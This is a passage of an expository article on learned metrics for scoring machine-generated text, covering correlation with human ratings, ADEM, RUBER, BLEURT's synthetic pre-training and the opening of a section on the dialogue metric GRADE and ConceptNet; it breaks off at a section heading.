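# Learned text-quality metrics trained with synthetic data and knowledge graphs, from BLEURT and GRADE to language-model judges

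## Why text-quality metrics are trained, and how they are checked against people

A text-quality metric is a procedure for scoring text a computer has written, such as a translation, a summary or a chatbot's reply. Developers want such scores because human judges are slow and expensive, and a team that changes its system every day needs a score within minutes. Lin estimated in *ROUGE* (2004) that rating summaries by hand on a few points of language and content, at the scale of one large contest for summarization systems, would take more than 3,000 hours.

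The metrics that dominated until the late 2010s are fixed formulas that count shared words. A learned metric instead uses a model trained on examples of good and bad text to score new text roughly as people would. More recently, developers have also prompted large language models to rate text. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 metrics, 18 of which were OpenAI models given different instructions. The usual test for all these types of metric is how well their scores agree with human ratings.

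### Word overlap and the one-to-many problem

Kishore Papineni and colleagues published BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation, and Lin developed ROUGE to score summaries. Both compare the text being scored, called the candidate, with a reference that a person wrote for the same input. They count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It usually takes the geometric mean of the shares for runs of one to four words, then lowers the result if the candidate is too short. ROUGE is based on recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. A variant called ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

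Lin illustrates the difference with the reference "police killed the gunman" and two candidates, "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares exactly one two-word run with the reference ("the gunman"), so a count of two-word runs rates them equally, although the second reverses who killed whom. ROUGE-L gives the first candidate 0.75 and the second 0.5, because the longest sequence shared with the reference is three words out of four for the first and two out of four for the second.

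Word-overlap formulas such as BLEU work tolerably when a good answer has to contain certain words, but a good reply in conversation may share no words with the reference. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, give an example in which one person suggests a movie for the evening. The reference reply is "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." The system's reply is "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" The system's reply is acceptable, but its BLEU score is 0 because it has no words in common with the reference.

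The formula also leaves out the earlier conversation. In a variant of the same exchange from *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* (Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2017), one person suggests a movie and the system proposes something active, which is a fine answer. That answer would make no sense if the person had asked about good recent movies, but its overlap with the reference would be the same.

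In dialogue, one context allows many good replies, but a reference records only one of them. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem. Translation has a milder form of it, because the source sentence fixes most of what a good translation must contain. Collecting several references per context helps a little, but Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, judge it infeasible to collect enough to cover the space of possible replies. Many later designers therefore moved from reference-based metrics, which compare the text with a human-written answer, to reference-free metrics, which take only the context and the text as input.

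### Correlation with human ratings

To test a metric, researchers run it on texts that people have already rated and calculate the correlation between its scores and the ratings. Correlation ranges from -1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), with 0 meaning no relation. Three versions are common. Pearson correlation uses the values themselves and is highest when plotting the scores against the ratings gives a rising straight line. Spearman correlation applies Pearson's formula to the ranks instead of the values. Kendall correlation is based on how often the metric and the people put the same text ahead, across all pairs of texts.

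Suppose five replies have received these invented scores:

| Reply | Human rating (1–5) | Metric score (0–100) | Human rank | Metric rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 90 | 5 | 5 |

The Pearson calculation multiplies each reply's difference from the average human rating (3) by its difference from the average metric score (38), then adds the five products to get 170. With the same spread of ratings and scores, a perfect straight line would have given about 197, so the correlation is 170/197, or 0.86. The same procedure applied to the ranks gives a Spearman correlation of 0.90. For Kendall, the metric orders nine of the ten pairs of replies as people do and gets one wrong (B and C), so the correlation is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.80. If reply E's metric score were 50 instead of 90, Spearman and Kendall would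 not change because the order would be the same, but Pearson would rise to 0.90 because the points would lie closer to a straight line.

A "correlation of 0.8" therefore means little unless one knows which kind it is. It is also easy to overestimate how well a metric with a moderate correlation predicts human ratings. In tests by Yeh and colleagues, the learned dialogue metric GRADE reached a Pearson correlation of 0.566 on one set of chit-chat replies, the highest of all the metrics they ran on it. The square of a Pearson correlation is the share of the variance in human ratings that a straight-line prediction from the metric accounts for. Here it is 0.32, which leaves about two thirds of the variance unexplained. The typical error of such a prediction is 82 percent of the error from giving every reply the average rating. If ratings and scores jointly follow a normal distribution, the metric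 picks the better of two replies about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

Some of the unexplained variation is noise in the ratings, which no metric could predict. This noise is smaller when more people rate each text, because averaging their ratings cancels out some of their individual differences.

### Turn level, dialogue level and system level

Researchers also have to choose what counts as one data point in the correlation. At turn level, each point is a single reply with its rating. At dialogue level, each point is a whole conversation with one overall human rating. At system level, each point is a system, with its human scores and its metric scores averaged separately. Lin tested ROUGE at system level, on groups of 6 to 18 summarization systems.

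System-level correlations tend to be much higher than turn-level ones, because averaging over hundreds of texts removes most of the noise. But they are computed from very few points, one per system. With only two systems, a straight line always passes through both points, so barring a tie, the correlation is 1 if the metric ranks the systems in the same order as people do and -1 if it ranks them in the opposite order. A metric that ranked the two systems at random would get a correlation of 1 half the time.

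Two of the data sets that Yeh and colleagues used contain replies from only two systems each, so every system-level correlation for them is 1 or -1. On one of the two, made from everyday conversations, BLEU has a system-level correlation of 1, but its turn-level correlation is 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. GRADE has a system-level correlation of -1 and a turn-level correlation of 0.28. The system-level results therefore don't show that BLEU is the better metric.

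The choice matters with more systems too. Gao and colleagues combined the three correlation formulas with four ways of grouping the scores, and on a widely used set of rated summaries, no two of the twelve combinations ranked the metrics identically. They then tested how well each combination distinguished one metric from another, and how stable its ranking of metrics was when they split the data in half. Pearson correlation over all texts pooled did best on both tests, and system-level grouping did worst. With pooling, however, part of a metric's correlation can come just from giving low scores to everything from a weak system, without distinguishing that system's better replies from its worse ones.

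### How overlap scores fared on dialogue

Liu and colleagues compared BLEU, ROUGE and similar scores with human ratings of dialogue replies. They recruited 25 volunteers from a computer science department and kept the 23 whose ratings agreed sufficiently with the others'. The dialogues were casual exchanges on Twitter and technical help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. For each source, the volunteers saw 20 contexts with five replies each and rated every reply from 1 to 5. One reply was drawn at random, three were chosen or written by different dialogue systems, and one was written by a person.

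On Twitter, the best metric was BLEU restricted to runs of one and two words, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.39 with human ratings. On Ubuntu, no metric had a correlation that differed significantly from zero. The usual four-word BLEU gave all but four replies a score near zero, because replies almost never share four consecutive words with a reference. By contrast, the average ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95. People therefore agreed on which replies were good, but the metrics did not measure this well.

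Even the 0.39 correlation was an artifact of the Twitter data, in which every utterance began with a marker for who was speaking, and these markers supplied many of the matching word pairs. A year later, Lowe and colleagues, a team that included most of the same researchers, removed the markers. The correlation fell to 0.08, and no overlap score remained significant. They also collected a larger set of rated Twitter replies, in which people gave 237 replies a 4 or a 5 on a five-point scale. When converted to the same scale, BLEU and ROUGE both scored 147 of these replies at 2 or below.

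Liu and colleagues ended by suggesting that the metric be learned from data, perhaps from human ratings like their own. They worried, however, that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them.

### ADEM: learning from ratings

Lowe and colleagues took up the suggestion with ADEM, short for automatic dialogue evaluation model. They used Amazon's crowdsourcing site to gather 4,104 rated replies to 1,026 Twitter contexts. The replies came from people, two systems that retrieve existing utterances, and one that writes new text. Each reply got one rating from 1 to 5, and ADEM was trained on 2,872 of the replies.

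ADEM turns the context, the reference and the candidate reply into lists of numbers (vectors), here called **c**, **r** and **g**. The component that does this, a recurrent neural network, reads text word by word, and it had learned beforehand from unrated conversations by predicting the next utterance. The score is then

score = (**c** · M**g** + **r** · N**g** − α) / β

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and summing, and α and β are constants that put the initial scores into the range from 1 to 5. M and N are tables of weights, and they are all that the human ratings adjust. Training changes them so as to shrink the squared difference between ADEM's score and the human one. A reply scores well if, after this adjustment, its vector resembles those of the context and the reference. No shared words are necessary.

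On 616 replies whose contexts were not in its training data, ADEM had a Pearson correlation of 0.44 with human scores, compared with 0.12 for BLEU-2 and 0.15 for ROUGE. Its system-level correlation was 0.95, but this deserves little weight because it rests on four points (the three systems and the human writers). With four points, a correlation below 0.95 is not statistically significant by the usual test.

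In practice, a metric has to score systems that did not exist when its human ratings were collected. Lowe and colleagues imitated this by training ADEM without the replies from one source, then testing it on that source alone. The correlations were 0.20 and 0.03 for the two retrieval systems, 0.15 for the system that writes its own text and 0.15 for the human replies. Lowe and colleagues considered this a success for every source but one, which is generous because two of the three better correlations also miss significance at the 5 percent level by the Pearson measure. The correlations fell from 0.44 on all sources together for two reasons. ADEM had not been trained on the missing source, and replies from a single source differ less in quality, which lowers any correlation. Separating the two effects would require correlations for each source from an ADEM trained on all four, which the paper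 does not report.

ADEM did worse in later tests. On five sets of rated replies from outside Twitter, Yeh and colleagues found that its Pearson correlations with the ratings ranged from -0.14 to 0.06. On a sixth set, made up of Twitter conversations with replies from other systems, ADEM's correlation was 0.15, compared with 0.33 for ROUGE-L. *Re-evaluating ADEM* (Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed that merely reversing the word order could make the metric's scores wrong.

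### RUBER: learning without ratings

*RUBER* (Tao, Mou and colleagues, 2017) presents a metric built without ratings. Its reference-based half involves no training on the task. It represents the reply and the reference as vectors built from their words and measures the angle between them, so related words count as well as identical ones. The other half is a neural network that takes only the preceding message and the reply, and scores how well they fit.

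That network needs examples of bad replies, and the trick is to get them for free. For each real message and its real answer, the training program draws another answer at random from the whole collection. This is a negative sample, a reply that serves in training as an example of a bad answer to the given context. The program then computes the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

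loss = max(0, Δ − score of real reply + score of random reply)

Δ is a margin that the designers choose. Suppose it is 0.1. If the real reply scores 0.60 and the random one 0.55, the loss is 0.05, and training pushes the two scores apart. If they score 0.80 and 0.30, the loss is 0 and nothing changes. The network is trained only to score the real reply at least Δ higher than the random one, and is never given a rating of how good a reply is.

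Tao and colleagues trained one half of RUBER on about 1.45 million message–reply pairs from the Chinese forum Douban, without any human ratings. They put the scores from both halves on the same scale and averaged them. Nine volunteers then rated replies from two dialogue systems as 0, 1 or 2. Within each system, the averaged score had a Pearson correlation of 0.45 to 0.46 with the ratings, and the trained half alone reached 0.41 to 0.43. The volunteers' average correlation with one another was 0.47 to 0.49, so the paper describes the metric's correlation as near-human. This comparison favors the metric if its scores were compared with the volunteers' averages, which contain less noise than any one person's ratings. But RUBER did roughly as well within single systems as ADEM did on four sources pooled together, where a high correlation is easier to reach.

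Wrong replies drawn at random from a forum are nearly always off topic, so a network can do well in training by checking whether the topic matches. This leaves it poorly prepared for replies that are on topic but wrong. *GRADE* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2020) was among the later papers that used wrong replies chosen to resemble the right one.

### The coverage problem

A metric's coverage is the range of outputs and errors a system may produce that the metric's training has prepared it to score. ADEM's training data lacked variety, as it covered one website, three systems from the mid-2010s and some crowd workers. More ratings of the same kind would not have changed much, since ADEM came close to its final correlation with half of its training data.

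Yeh and colleagues note that a metric trained on ratings may overfit to the topics and systems in the rated set. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) distinguishes two ways in which texts drift away from the training data. Domain drift is a change of subject matter or task. Quality drift occurs as systems improve. A metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart, because its training data contained few texts that good. Translation researchers have relatively many ratings, thanks to a yearly contest for metrics, yet the training sets that Sellam and colleagues drew from it for 2017 and 2018 held only 5,360 and 9,492 rated sentences. The 2019 set held 147,691. All the official test sentences came from news.

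RUBER is trained without human ratings, but its performance still depends on the conversations it learned from. Yeh and colleagues trained it on a collection of everyday English dialogues and tested it on three sets of replies from newer systems, including one set drawn from the same collection. Its correlations with human ratings were slightly below zero on all three.

### BERT, pre-training and fine-tuning

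Part of the trouble was that these early networks had been trained on so little text. BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) introduced at Google, was trained on much more. It reads a passage in both directions at once and produces a vector for every word, so the same word gets different vectors in different sentences.

BERT's training has two stages. Pre-training uses plentiful unlabeled text, about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. The program picks 15 percent of the word pieces at random, hides most of them, and trains the network to guess the originals. It also trains the network to tell whether one sentence really followed another or came from elsewhere in the collection, much as RUBER is trained to tell real replies from random ones. Fine-tuning then adapts the network to one task with a much smaller labeled set. The developer adds a single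 output layer and continues training all the weights, which takes about an hour on Google's specialized hardware.

Turning BERT into a metric is then simple. The developer feeds it a reference and a candidate, or a context and a reply, as the pair of sentences, and the added layer converts BERT's summary vector for the pair into a score. The gain can be large: in tests by Yeh and colleagues, replacing RUBER's older word vectors and recurrent network with BERT raised its correlation on one dataset from -0.03 to 0.31. A few thousand human ratings can be enough to fine-tune a reference-based metric. But as Sellam and colleagues point out, those ratings should come from the same kind of text that the metric will score, and no such ratings exist for a system that hasn't been built yet.

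## BLEURT, a 2020 metric trained on millions of damaged sentences

Sellam and colleagues at Google built BLEURT on the idea that damaging a good sentence is easy and needs no human rater. They automatically altered Wikipedia sentences to produce millions of damaged ones, and trained BERT to predict how each compared with its original. They then fine-tuned the network on human ratings.

BLEURT is a reference-based metric for English. Its name stands for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy with Representations from Transformers, after BLEU and the Transformer, the type of neural network BERT belongs to.

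### Three stages of training

BLEURT starts as ordinary BERT. Sellam and colleagues used two public versions, BERT-Large with 24 layers and BERT-Base with 12, so BLEURT also comes in two sizes. BERT's original training gives the network a general grasp of English but doesn't teach it to judge quality.

The second stage, pre-training on synthetic data, runs for 800,000 steps, each on 32 pairs of an original and an altered sentence. This is about four passes through the data, and most of the benefit came in the first two.

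The third stage is fine-tuning on human ratings, which takes another 40,000 steps. The layer added to BERT computes the score from the summary vector **v**:

score = **w** · **v** + b

Here **w** is a list of weights and b is a constant. The loss is the average squared error over the N rated pairs:

loss = (1/N) × Σ (human rating − score)²

If people rated two candidates 0.8 and 0.2 and the network scored them 0.6 and 0.3, the loss would be (0.04 + 0.01)/2, or 0.025. Training lowers the loss by adjusting **w**, b and all the weights inside BERT.

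The ratings came from the yearly metrics contest at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Raters score a translation's adequacy, meaning how well it conveys the content of the source sentence or of a reference translation (Mathur, Wei and colleagues, 2020, *Results of the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*). The public collection, the largest of its kind at the time, had about 260,000 ratings, all of them for news text (Sellam and Parikh, 2020, *Evaluating Natural Language Generation with BLEURT*).

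Ordinary BERT fine-tuned only on these ratings is already a good metric. But Sellam and Parikh consider that approach brittle because of domain drift and quality drift, so they added the synthetic stage to extend the metric's coverage beyond the rated translations.

### Making 6.5 million altered sentences

Ideally, the synthetic pairs would resemble the outputs that the metric will later score. Since those outputs were unavailable, Sellam and colleagues aimed to vary both the subjects of the original sentences and the kinds of alteration. They thought that existing collections of related sentence pairs might lack typical errors of text generators, such as omissions, repetitions and nonsensical substitutions, so they took 1.8 million segments of Wikipedia text, each roughly a sentence, and altered them in three ways.

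**Mask-filling** reuses BERT's original training task. The program hides up to 15 words of the sentence, either scattered or in a row, and BERT fills the gaps with words that fit. The program looks for a combination of words that fit together, because filling each gap separately can produce oddities such as a string of commas. In "The bridge opened in 1932 and carries road traffic", BERT might replace "road" with "rail". The new sentence still reads well, but its meaning may have changed.

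**Back-translation** uses a translation system to translate a sentence into another language and then back into English. The result is often a paraphrase, which gives the network examples of different wording with the same meaning. Word-overlap formulas handle these cases badly. When the translation system makes a mistake, the result contains a realistic error instead.

**Word dropping** deletes random words from about 30 percent of the sentences already altered by the other methods. It can remove any number of words up to the length of the sentence, so some candidates end up almost empty. Sellam and colleagues included it to prepare the metric for systems that break off mid-sentence or produce nothing.

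The three methods produced about 6.5 million altered sentences, or three to four per segment. Not all of these are worse than the original, since a back-translated sentence may be just as good and BERT may fill a gap with a harmless synonym. The network therefore also needs information about how much each alteration matters.

### Scores that stand in for ratings

Paying people to rate 6.5 million pairs was out of the question, so Sellam and colleagues labeled the pairs with existing metrics and models. They call these labels pre-training signals. There are six types, which together give 15 numbers for each pair:

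| Signal | What it measures | Numbers per pair |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Share of the altered sentence's word runs that occur in the original | 1 |
| ROUGE | Shared words or word runs, as precision, recall and a combination of the two (the F-score) | 3 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of the words' BERT vectors, also as precision, recall and F-score | 3 |
| Back-translation likelihood | How probable each sentence is as a round-trip translation of the other | 4 |
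| Entailment | Probabilities that the original implies the altered sentence, contradicts it, or does neither | 3 |
| Back-translation flag | Whether the alteration came from back-translation or from mask-filling | 1 |

BERTScore measures word overlap but gives partial credit for similar words. It matches each word in one sentence with the word in the other that has the most similar BERT vector, then averages the similarities. "Sofa" and "couch" count as a close match, whereas BLEU and ROUGE treat them as different words.

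The back-translation likelihood uses translation models as judges of meaning. To compute it through French, the program first finds the most probable French translation of the original. A French-to-English model then gives the probability P of getting the altered sentence from that French text. The signal is

log P(altered sentence | French translation) / number of tokens in the altered sentence

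where tokens are words or pieces of words. Strictly, the calculation should add up the probabilities over every possible French translation, but that is impossible in practice, so Sellam and colleagues used only the best one. The division is there because each further token lowers the probability of the whole sentence. Suppose one altered sentence has six tokens and a probability of one in a thousand, and another has twelve tokens and a probability of one in a million. Both get a score of about −1.15 with natural logarithms, as they are equally probable per token. The program repeats the calculation with the two sentences swapped, and then does both again through German, which makes four numbers.

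The entailment signal comes from a separate copy of BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs labeled by logical relation. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.

### A worked example

The table compares three altered versions of the seven-word sentence "the cat sat on the red mat" by ROUGE-1, the form of ROUGE that counts single words. The last column gives the label that an accurate entailment model should rate most likely.

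| Altered sentence | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 precision | Entailment label |
|---|---|---|---|
| the cat sat on the mat | 6/7 | 6/6 | Entails |
| the cat sat on the blue mat | 6/7 | 6/7 | Contradicts |
| the cat sat on the red rug | 6/7 | 6/7 | Entails |

Dropping "red" and changing it to "blue" give the same recall, because both keep six of the original's seven words. But dropping it only leaves out a detail, while changing it makes the sentence false, and the entailment signal separates the two. Precision also differs between them, but only because "blue" isn't in the original. The harmless change from "mat" to "rug" has the same precision and recall as the change to "blue".

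Entailment alone also misses some errors. It would treat "The cat sat" as faultless, because that badly truncated sentence still follows from the original. ROUGE recall falls to 3/7 because four of the seven words are missing. Each type of signal covers errors that another misses, which is a good reason to train on several at once.

For the numerical signals, the loss is again a squared error. With ROUGE, the network has to predict three numbers, and the loss for a pair is

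ROUGE loss = [(error in precision)² + (error in recall)² + (error in F-score)²] / 3

For the sentence without "red", the correct values are 1, 0.857 and 0.923. If the network predicted 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, its ROUGE loss would be about 0.006. In practice, the program first rescales all the numerical signals. The entailment signal and the back-translation flag are choices between categories, so their loss is cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct category.

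The total loss combines all the signals over the M synthetic pairs:

total loss = (1/M) × Σ over pairs Σ over signals (γ × loss for that signal)

The weight γ sets how much each signal counts. Sellam and colleagues tried different weights and kept those that worked best on WMT ratings they had set aside from 2017. To limit the number of combinations, they gave BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore one shared weight, the four back-translation likelihoods another, and the entailment signal and the flag a third.

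Each signal has its own output layer on top of BERT's summary vector. Fine-tuning then starts from BERT itself, whose weights have by then adapted to comparing sentences. Scoring a new candidate doesn't require the translation models or the entailment model.

### Agreement with translation ratings

Sellam and colleagues tested BLEURT on the WMT contests of 2017, 2018 and 2019, using translations into English from seven languages each year. They fine-tuned it only on ratings from earlier contests. To measure how much the synthetic stage adds, they also trained versions without it. The table gives the average Kendall correlation with human ratings of single sentences, multiplied by 100.

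| Metric | WMT17 | WMT18 | WMT19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence BLEU | 32.4 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| BERTScore (with RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT) | 58.0 | 32.9 | 32.0 |
| BLEURT-Base without synthetic stage | 56.8 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| BLEURT-Base | 61.0 | 34.9 | 33.6 |
| BLEURT-Large without synthetic stage | 59.8 | 34.5 | 33.2 |
| BLEURT-Large | 62.5 | 35.6 | 33.8 |
| *Rated sentences for training* | *5,360* | *9,492* | *147,691* |

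The full BLEURT-Large had the highest average in all three years. The synthetic stage improved both model sizes every year, and the small model trained with that stage did slightly better than the large model trained without it. The biggest gain was 7.4 points, for the small model on Chinese-to-English translations in 2017.

These gains are modest in practical terms. Leaving ties aside, a Kendall correlation of 0.625 means the metric orders about 81 percent of sentence pairs as people do. Without the synthetic stage, the large model orders 80 percent of pairs that way. Sellam and Parikh describe BLEURT as about 48 percent more accurate than BLEU on WMT19, which matches the ratio of the two Kendall correlations. The share of pairs ordered correctly rises from 61 percent with BLEU to 67 percent with BLEURT.

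The benefit of the synthetic stage also shrank after 2017, falling for the large model from 2.7 points to 1.1 and then 0.6. Sellam and colleagues attribute this to the larger sets of human ratings in later years, which leave less for synthetic data to add. That is plausible, but it doesn't fit the small model well, whose gain fell from 4.2 points to 1.3 when the number of ratings less than doubled, then stayed at 1.3 when the number grew more than fifteenfold. Noise is probably part of the explanation. The contest organizers reported that the human ratings for 2018 and 2019 were less reliable, which lowers every metric's correlation and shrinks the differences between metrics.

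WMT itself used another measure in those two years to deal with the noise. It discards pairs of translations whose ratings differ by less than 25 points out of 100, because, as Mathur and colleagues explain, people may have considered them equally good. It then computes a Kendall-style score from the remaining pairs. On this measure, BLEURT-Large and BERTScore tied at 33.6 in 2019, although BERTScore is not trained on human ratings.

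Later in 2020, a larger team including all three of BLEURT's creators repeated the comparison on the WMT19 data. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (Sellam, Pu and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 0.339 on the official measure for BLEURT and 0.326 for a large BERT fine-tuned in the same way without the synthetic stage. At system level, the small BERT without synthetic training had the highest average Pearson correlation, 0.974, ahead of BLEURT at 0.966 and the large BERT at 0.958. Nearly all of this difference comes from one language, Gujarati. Averaged over the other six, all three models score between 0.981 and 0.983, so the synthetic stage made little difference to the ranking of whole systems in that test.

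The same team also built a version for other languages but left out the synthetic stage because early experiments with it had been inconclusive. Training on human ratings from several languages at once seemed more useful.

### Quality drift

The WMT results come from training and test sets one year apart, but BLEURT was meant to cope with larger changes. Quality drift is hard to test directly because systems take years to improve, so Sellam and colleagues simulated it with the 2017 data. WMT had gathered 15 ratings for each translation in that data, enough to make the averages very reliable.

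They sorted the translations by rating into ten equal groups, from the worst (group 1) to the best (group 10). A translation from group B then entered the training set with probability

1 / B^α

and the test set with probability

1 / (11 − B)^α

The skew factor α controls how far apart the training and test sets are. At α = 0 nothing changes. At α = 1 the training set keeps every translation in the worst group but only one in ten from the best group. At α = 3 it keeps only one in a thousand from the best group. At that setting, about five sixths of the training examples come from the worst tenth of the translations, and about five sixths of the test examples come from the best tenth.

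As the test set became more skewed toward good translations, every metric correlated less with human judgments, including BLEU, which has no training data to go out of date. This shared decline comes from the task itself, because translations are harder to rank when they are all good. Mathur and colleagues note that even people struggle to rank systems of nearly equal quality.

Skewing the training data affected only BLEURT, the learned metric. Without synthetic pre-training, BLEURT fell below BERTScore at α = 1 and below sentence BLEU from α = 1.5 onward, but with it, BLEURT stayed ahead of both until α = 3. This is the paper's strongest evidence for synthetic pre-training, because the gain is far larger than in the ordinary WMT tests.

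The experiment does not separate the effect of training on mostly bad translations from the effect of training on fewer translations. Selecting for bad ones cuts the training set from 5,344 examples to about 1,090 at α = 1.5 and about 640 at α = 3. Sellam and colleagues describe no run with equally few examples of ordinary quality, so some of the drop in performance may come from the smaller training set alone. All the translations also date from the same year. Newer systems may make different kinds of errors as well as fewer errors, and this experiment cannot show how a metric would handle the new kinds.

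In *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems*, Wu, Cohen and Sennrich (2024) gathered Google Translate's output for the same sentences every week from May 2018 to March 2024, in 12 translation directions. They assumed that newer versions were better and checked how often each of eight metrics, which did not include BLEURT, preferred the newer of two versions less than a year apart. Each metric was clearly less accurate on later versions in at least seven of the 12 directions, but from English to German the metrics trained on human ratings improved. If later updates to Google Translate brought smaller improvements, the assumption that newer versions were better would be less reliable, which could explain some of the decline.

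*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) tested BLEURT and other metrics on different English-to-German translations of the same source text. For BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, the Spearman correlation with expert judgments was 0.449 for all translations and 0.220 for those without a major error. The other metrics' correlations also fell. Many good translations have the same or nearly the same expert score, which leaves little difference for any metric to detect.

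The most recent test used translations by large language models from 2025. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026), specialists marked the errors in 60 English translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen. Half came from a theoretical work that the models translated well, averaging 95 out of 100. On these, BLEURT's Pearson correlation with the specialists was 0.00, and none of the six other metrics correlated significantly either. On the other half, from a book of drug recipes with some disastrous translations, BLEURT's correlation was 0.18. Across all 60 it was 0.32, higher than for either half, because BLEURT gave the better-translated book higher scores on average. The sample is small, and ancient medicine is far from the news text in BLEURT's human ratings, so this tests domain drift as much as quality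 drift.

### Scoring a new task with few ratings

Sellam and colleagues examined domain drift with data from WebNLG, a 2017 contest in which systems turned lists of facts into fluent English. Each input listed one to five facts about something such as a building, a city or an artist. The data contained 4,677 sentence pairs, made from the outputs of nine systems on 223 inputs. People had rated the outputs separately for meaning, grammar and fluency.

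The team varied how much of this data the metric could use for fine-tuning, from none to about half. In some runs the test outputs came from systems absent from the training data, and in others from new inputs. They compared three versions of BLEURT:

- Ordinary BERT, fine-tuned only on WebNLG ratings, needed about a third of the data to beat the older metrics on most of the tests. On meaning, it still lagged behind when the test systems were new.
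- BERT with the synthetic stage was competitive after 836 training examples.
- BERT with the synthetic stage and the WMT translation ratings performed about as well as BERTScore without any WebNLG ratings.

The first two versions differ only in the synthetic stage, so comparing them gives good evidence that synthetic data reduces the need for human ratings. The result without WebNLG ratings is harder to interpret because no version used translation ratings without synthetic data, and the translation ratings might account for much of the success. Matching BERTScore is also a limited achievement, since BERTScore needs no ratings for any task.

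### Which signals helped

Sellam and colleagues tested which signals mattered with two sets of ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each one contributes. In one set, they pre-trained BLEURT on a single signal and compared it with a version that had no synthetic stage. In the other, they used every signal except one. Both sets used the WMT17 ratings.

Training the network to predict BERTScore, entailment or back-translation likelihoods improved the metric when each was used alone, and removing them made the full version worse. Training it to predict BLEU and ROUGE lowered its eventual agreement with people. Sellam and colleagues conclude that a training signal that agrees poorly with human judgment can harm the metric, even though later training on human ratings could in principle correct the problem.

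BLEURT's developers nevertheless kept BLEU and ROUGE in the metric. They reasoned that removing the two might help slightly on WMT17 but hurt on other tasks, where word overlap agrees better with human judgment. That is reasonable for a general-purpose metric, although the paper doesn't test it. *RoBLEURT Submission for the WMT2021 Metrics Task* (2022) expresses doubts about both the BLEU-type signals and the Wikipedia sentences, and instead describes synthetic training on translation data with randomly dropped words.

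The ablations also show a limit on what synthetic data can contribute. It is easy to generate any number of altered sentences, but their labels are only as good as the metrics and models that produce them. If none of these detects a certain kind of error, the network can learn that people object to it only from the human ratings, even if millions more synthetic examples are added.

### A comparison with a reference

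BLEURT's score measures how well a candidate matches one particular reference. According to Google Research's documentation for the software, it indicates whether the candidate is fluent and conveys the reference's meaning. The score does not clearly separate these two qualities, because raters' judgments of meaning tend to go along with fluency and, according to the same documentation, the synthetic noise blurs the distinction further. Google Research also warns that scores for single sentences are noisy and advises averaging over many. It now recommends BLEURT-20, a multilingual model that grew out of *Learning Compact Metrics for MT* (Pu, Chung and colleagues, 2021).

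BLEURT was neither designed for conversation nor trained on it. Its synthetic sentence pairs came from Wikipedia, and its ratings came from news translation and, in one experiment, from descriptions of facts. The metric does not take the preceding conversation as input, so it cannot check whether a reply fits. Sellam and colleagues trained it to tolerate different wordings of the same meaning, which solves much of the problem in translation. In dialogue, a good reply may also differ in meaning from the reference, and a metric trained like BLEURT is likely to score such a reply low. Researchers later ran BLEURT on dialogue replies as a baseline for metrics that take the context into account.

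## GRADE, a 2020 dialogue metric that uses a common-sense knowledge graph

GRADE (Graph-enhanced Representations for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation) is a reference-free metric for single replies in conversation. Huang and colleagues, at Sun Yat-sen University and the company Dark Matter AI, designed it to score coherence, which here means how well a reply follows from what the speakers have just said.

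The metric has two branches. One feeds the context and the reply to BERT. The other extracts their keywords and looks up how closely they are related in ConceptNet, a public graph of common-sense knowledge. The second branch is based on the idea that topics in a coherent conversation change in small steps, and that a small step should correspond to a short path in the graph.

In Huang and colleagues' opening example, one speaker suggests using a treadmill or getting a dog, and the other says they like the outdoors. The reply gives a love of eating as the reason for exercising. It shares no keyword with the context, but "exercise" has an obvious connection to "treadmill", and ConceptNet contains many such connections.

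### ConceptNet

The nodes of ConceptNet are ordinary words and phrases, and each edge is a simple statement about two of them, such as (dog, HasA, tail). *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with over 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of them English, and over 21 million edges. Its 36 core relations include UsedFor, PartOf, Causes, Synonym and Antonym. Most of the edges come from the online dictionary Wiktionary. Many everyday facts, such as the fact that a car is used for driving, come from the crowdsourcing project Open Mind Common Sense and from online games designed to collect them.

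A word with several meanings usually has a single node in the graph, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share the same connections. Some of the graph's statements are also wrong. According to *Augmenting End-to-End Dialog Systems with Commonsense Knowledge* (2017), human evaluators judged 15.5 percent of the statements in an earlier version false or vague.

Speer and colleagues also used the graph to improve word vectors. They started from vectors that other researchers had computed from very large text collections, and moved each word's vector to make this sum as small as possible:

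α × (distance from original position)² + Σ over linked words [β × (distance from linked word)²]

The constants α and β set how strongly the original position and each link pull on the vector. For example, if a word's vector were the single number 0 and its only linked word stayed fixed at 1, the best new position with equal constants would be 0.5. Words that ConceptNet connects therefore end up closer together than in the original vectors. The resulting vectors, called Numberbatch, have 300 numbers per word, and GRADE starts from these vectors.

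### Building a graph for one reply

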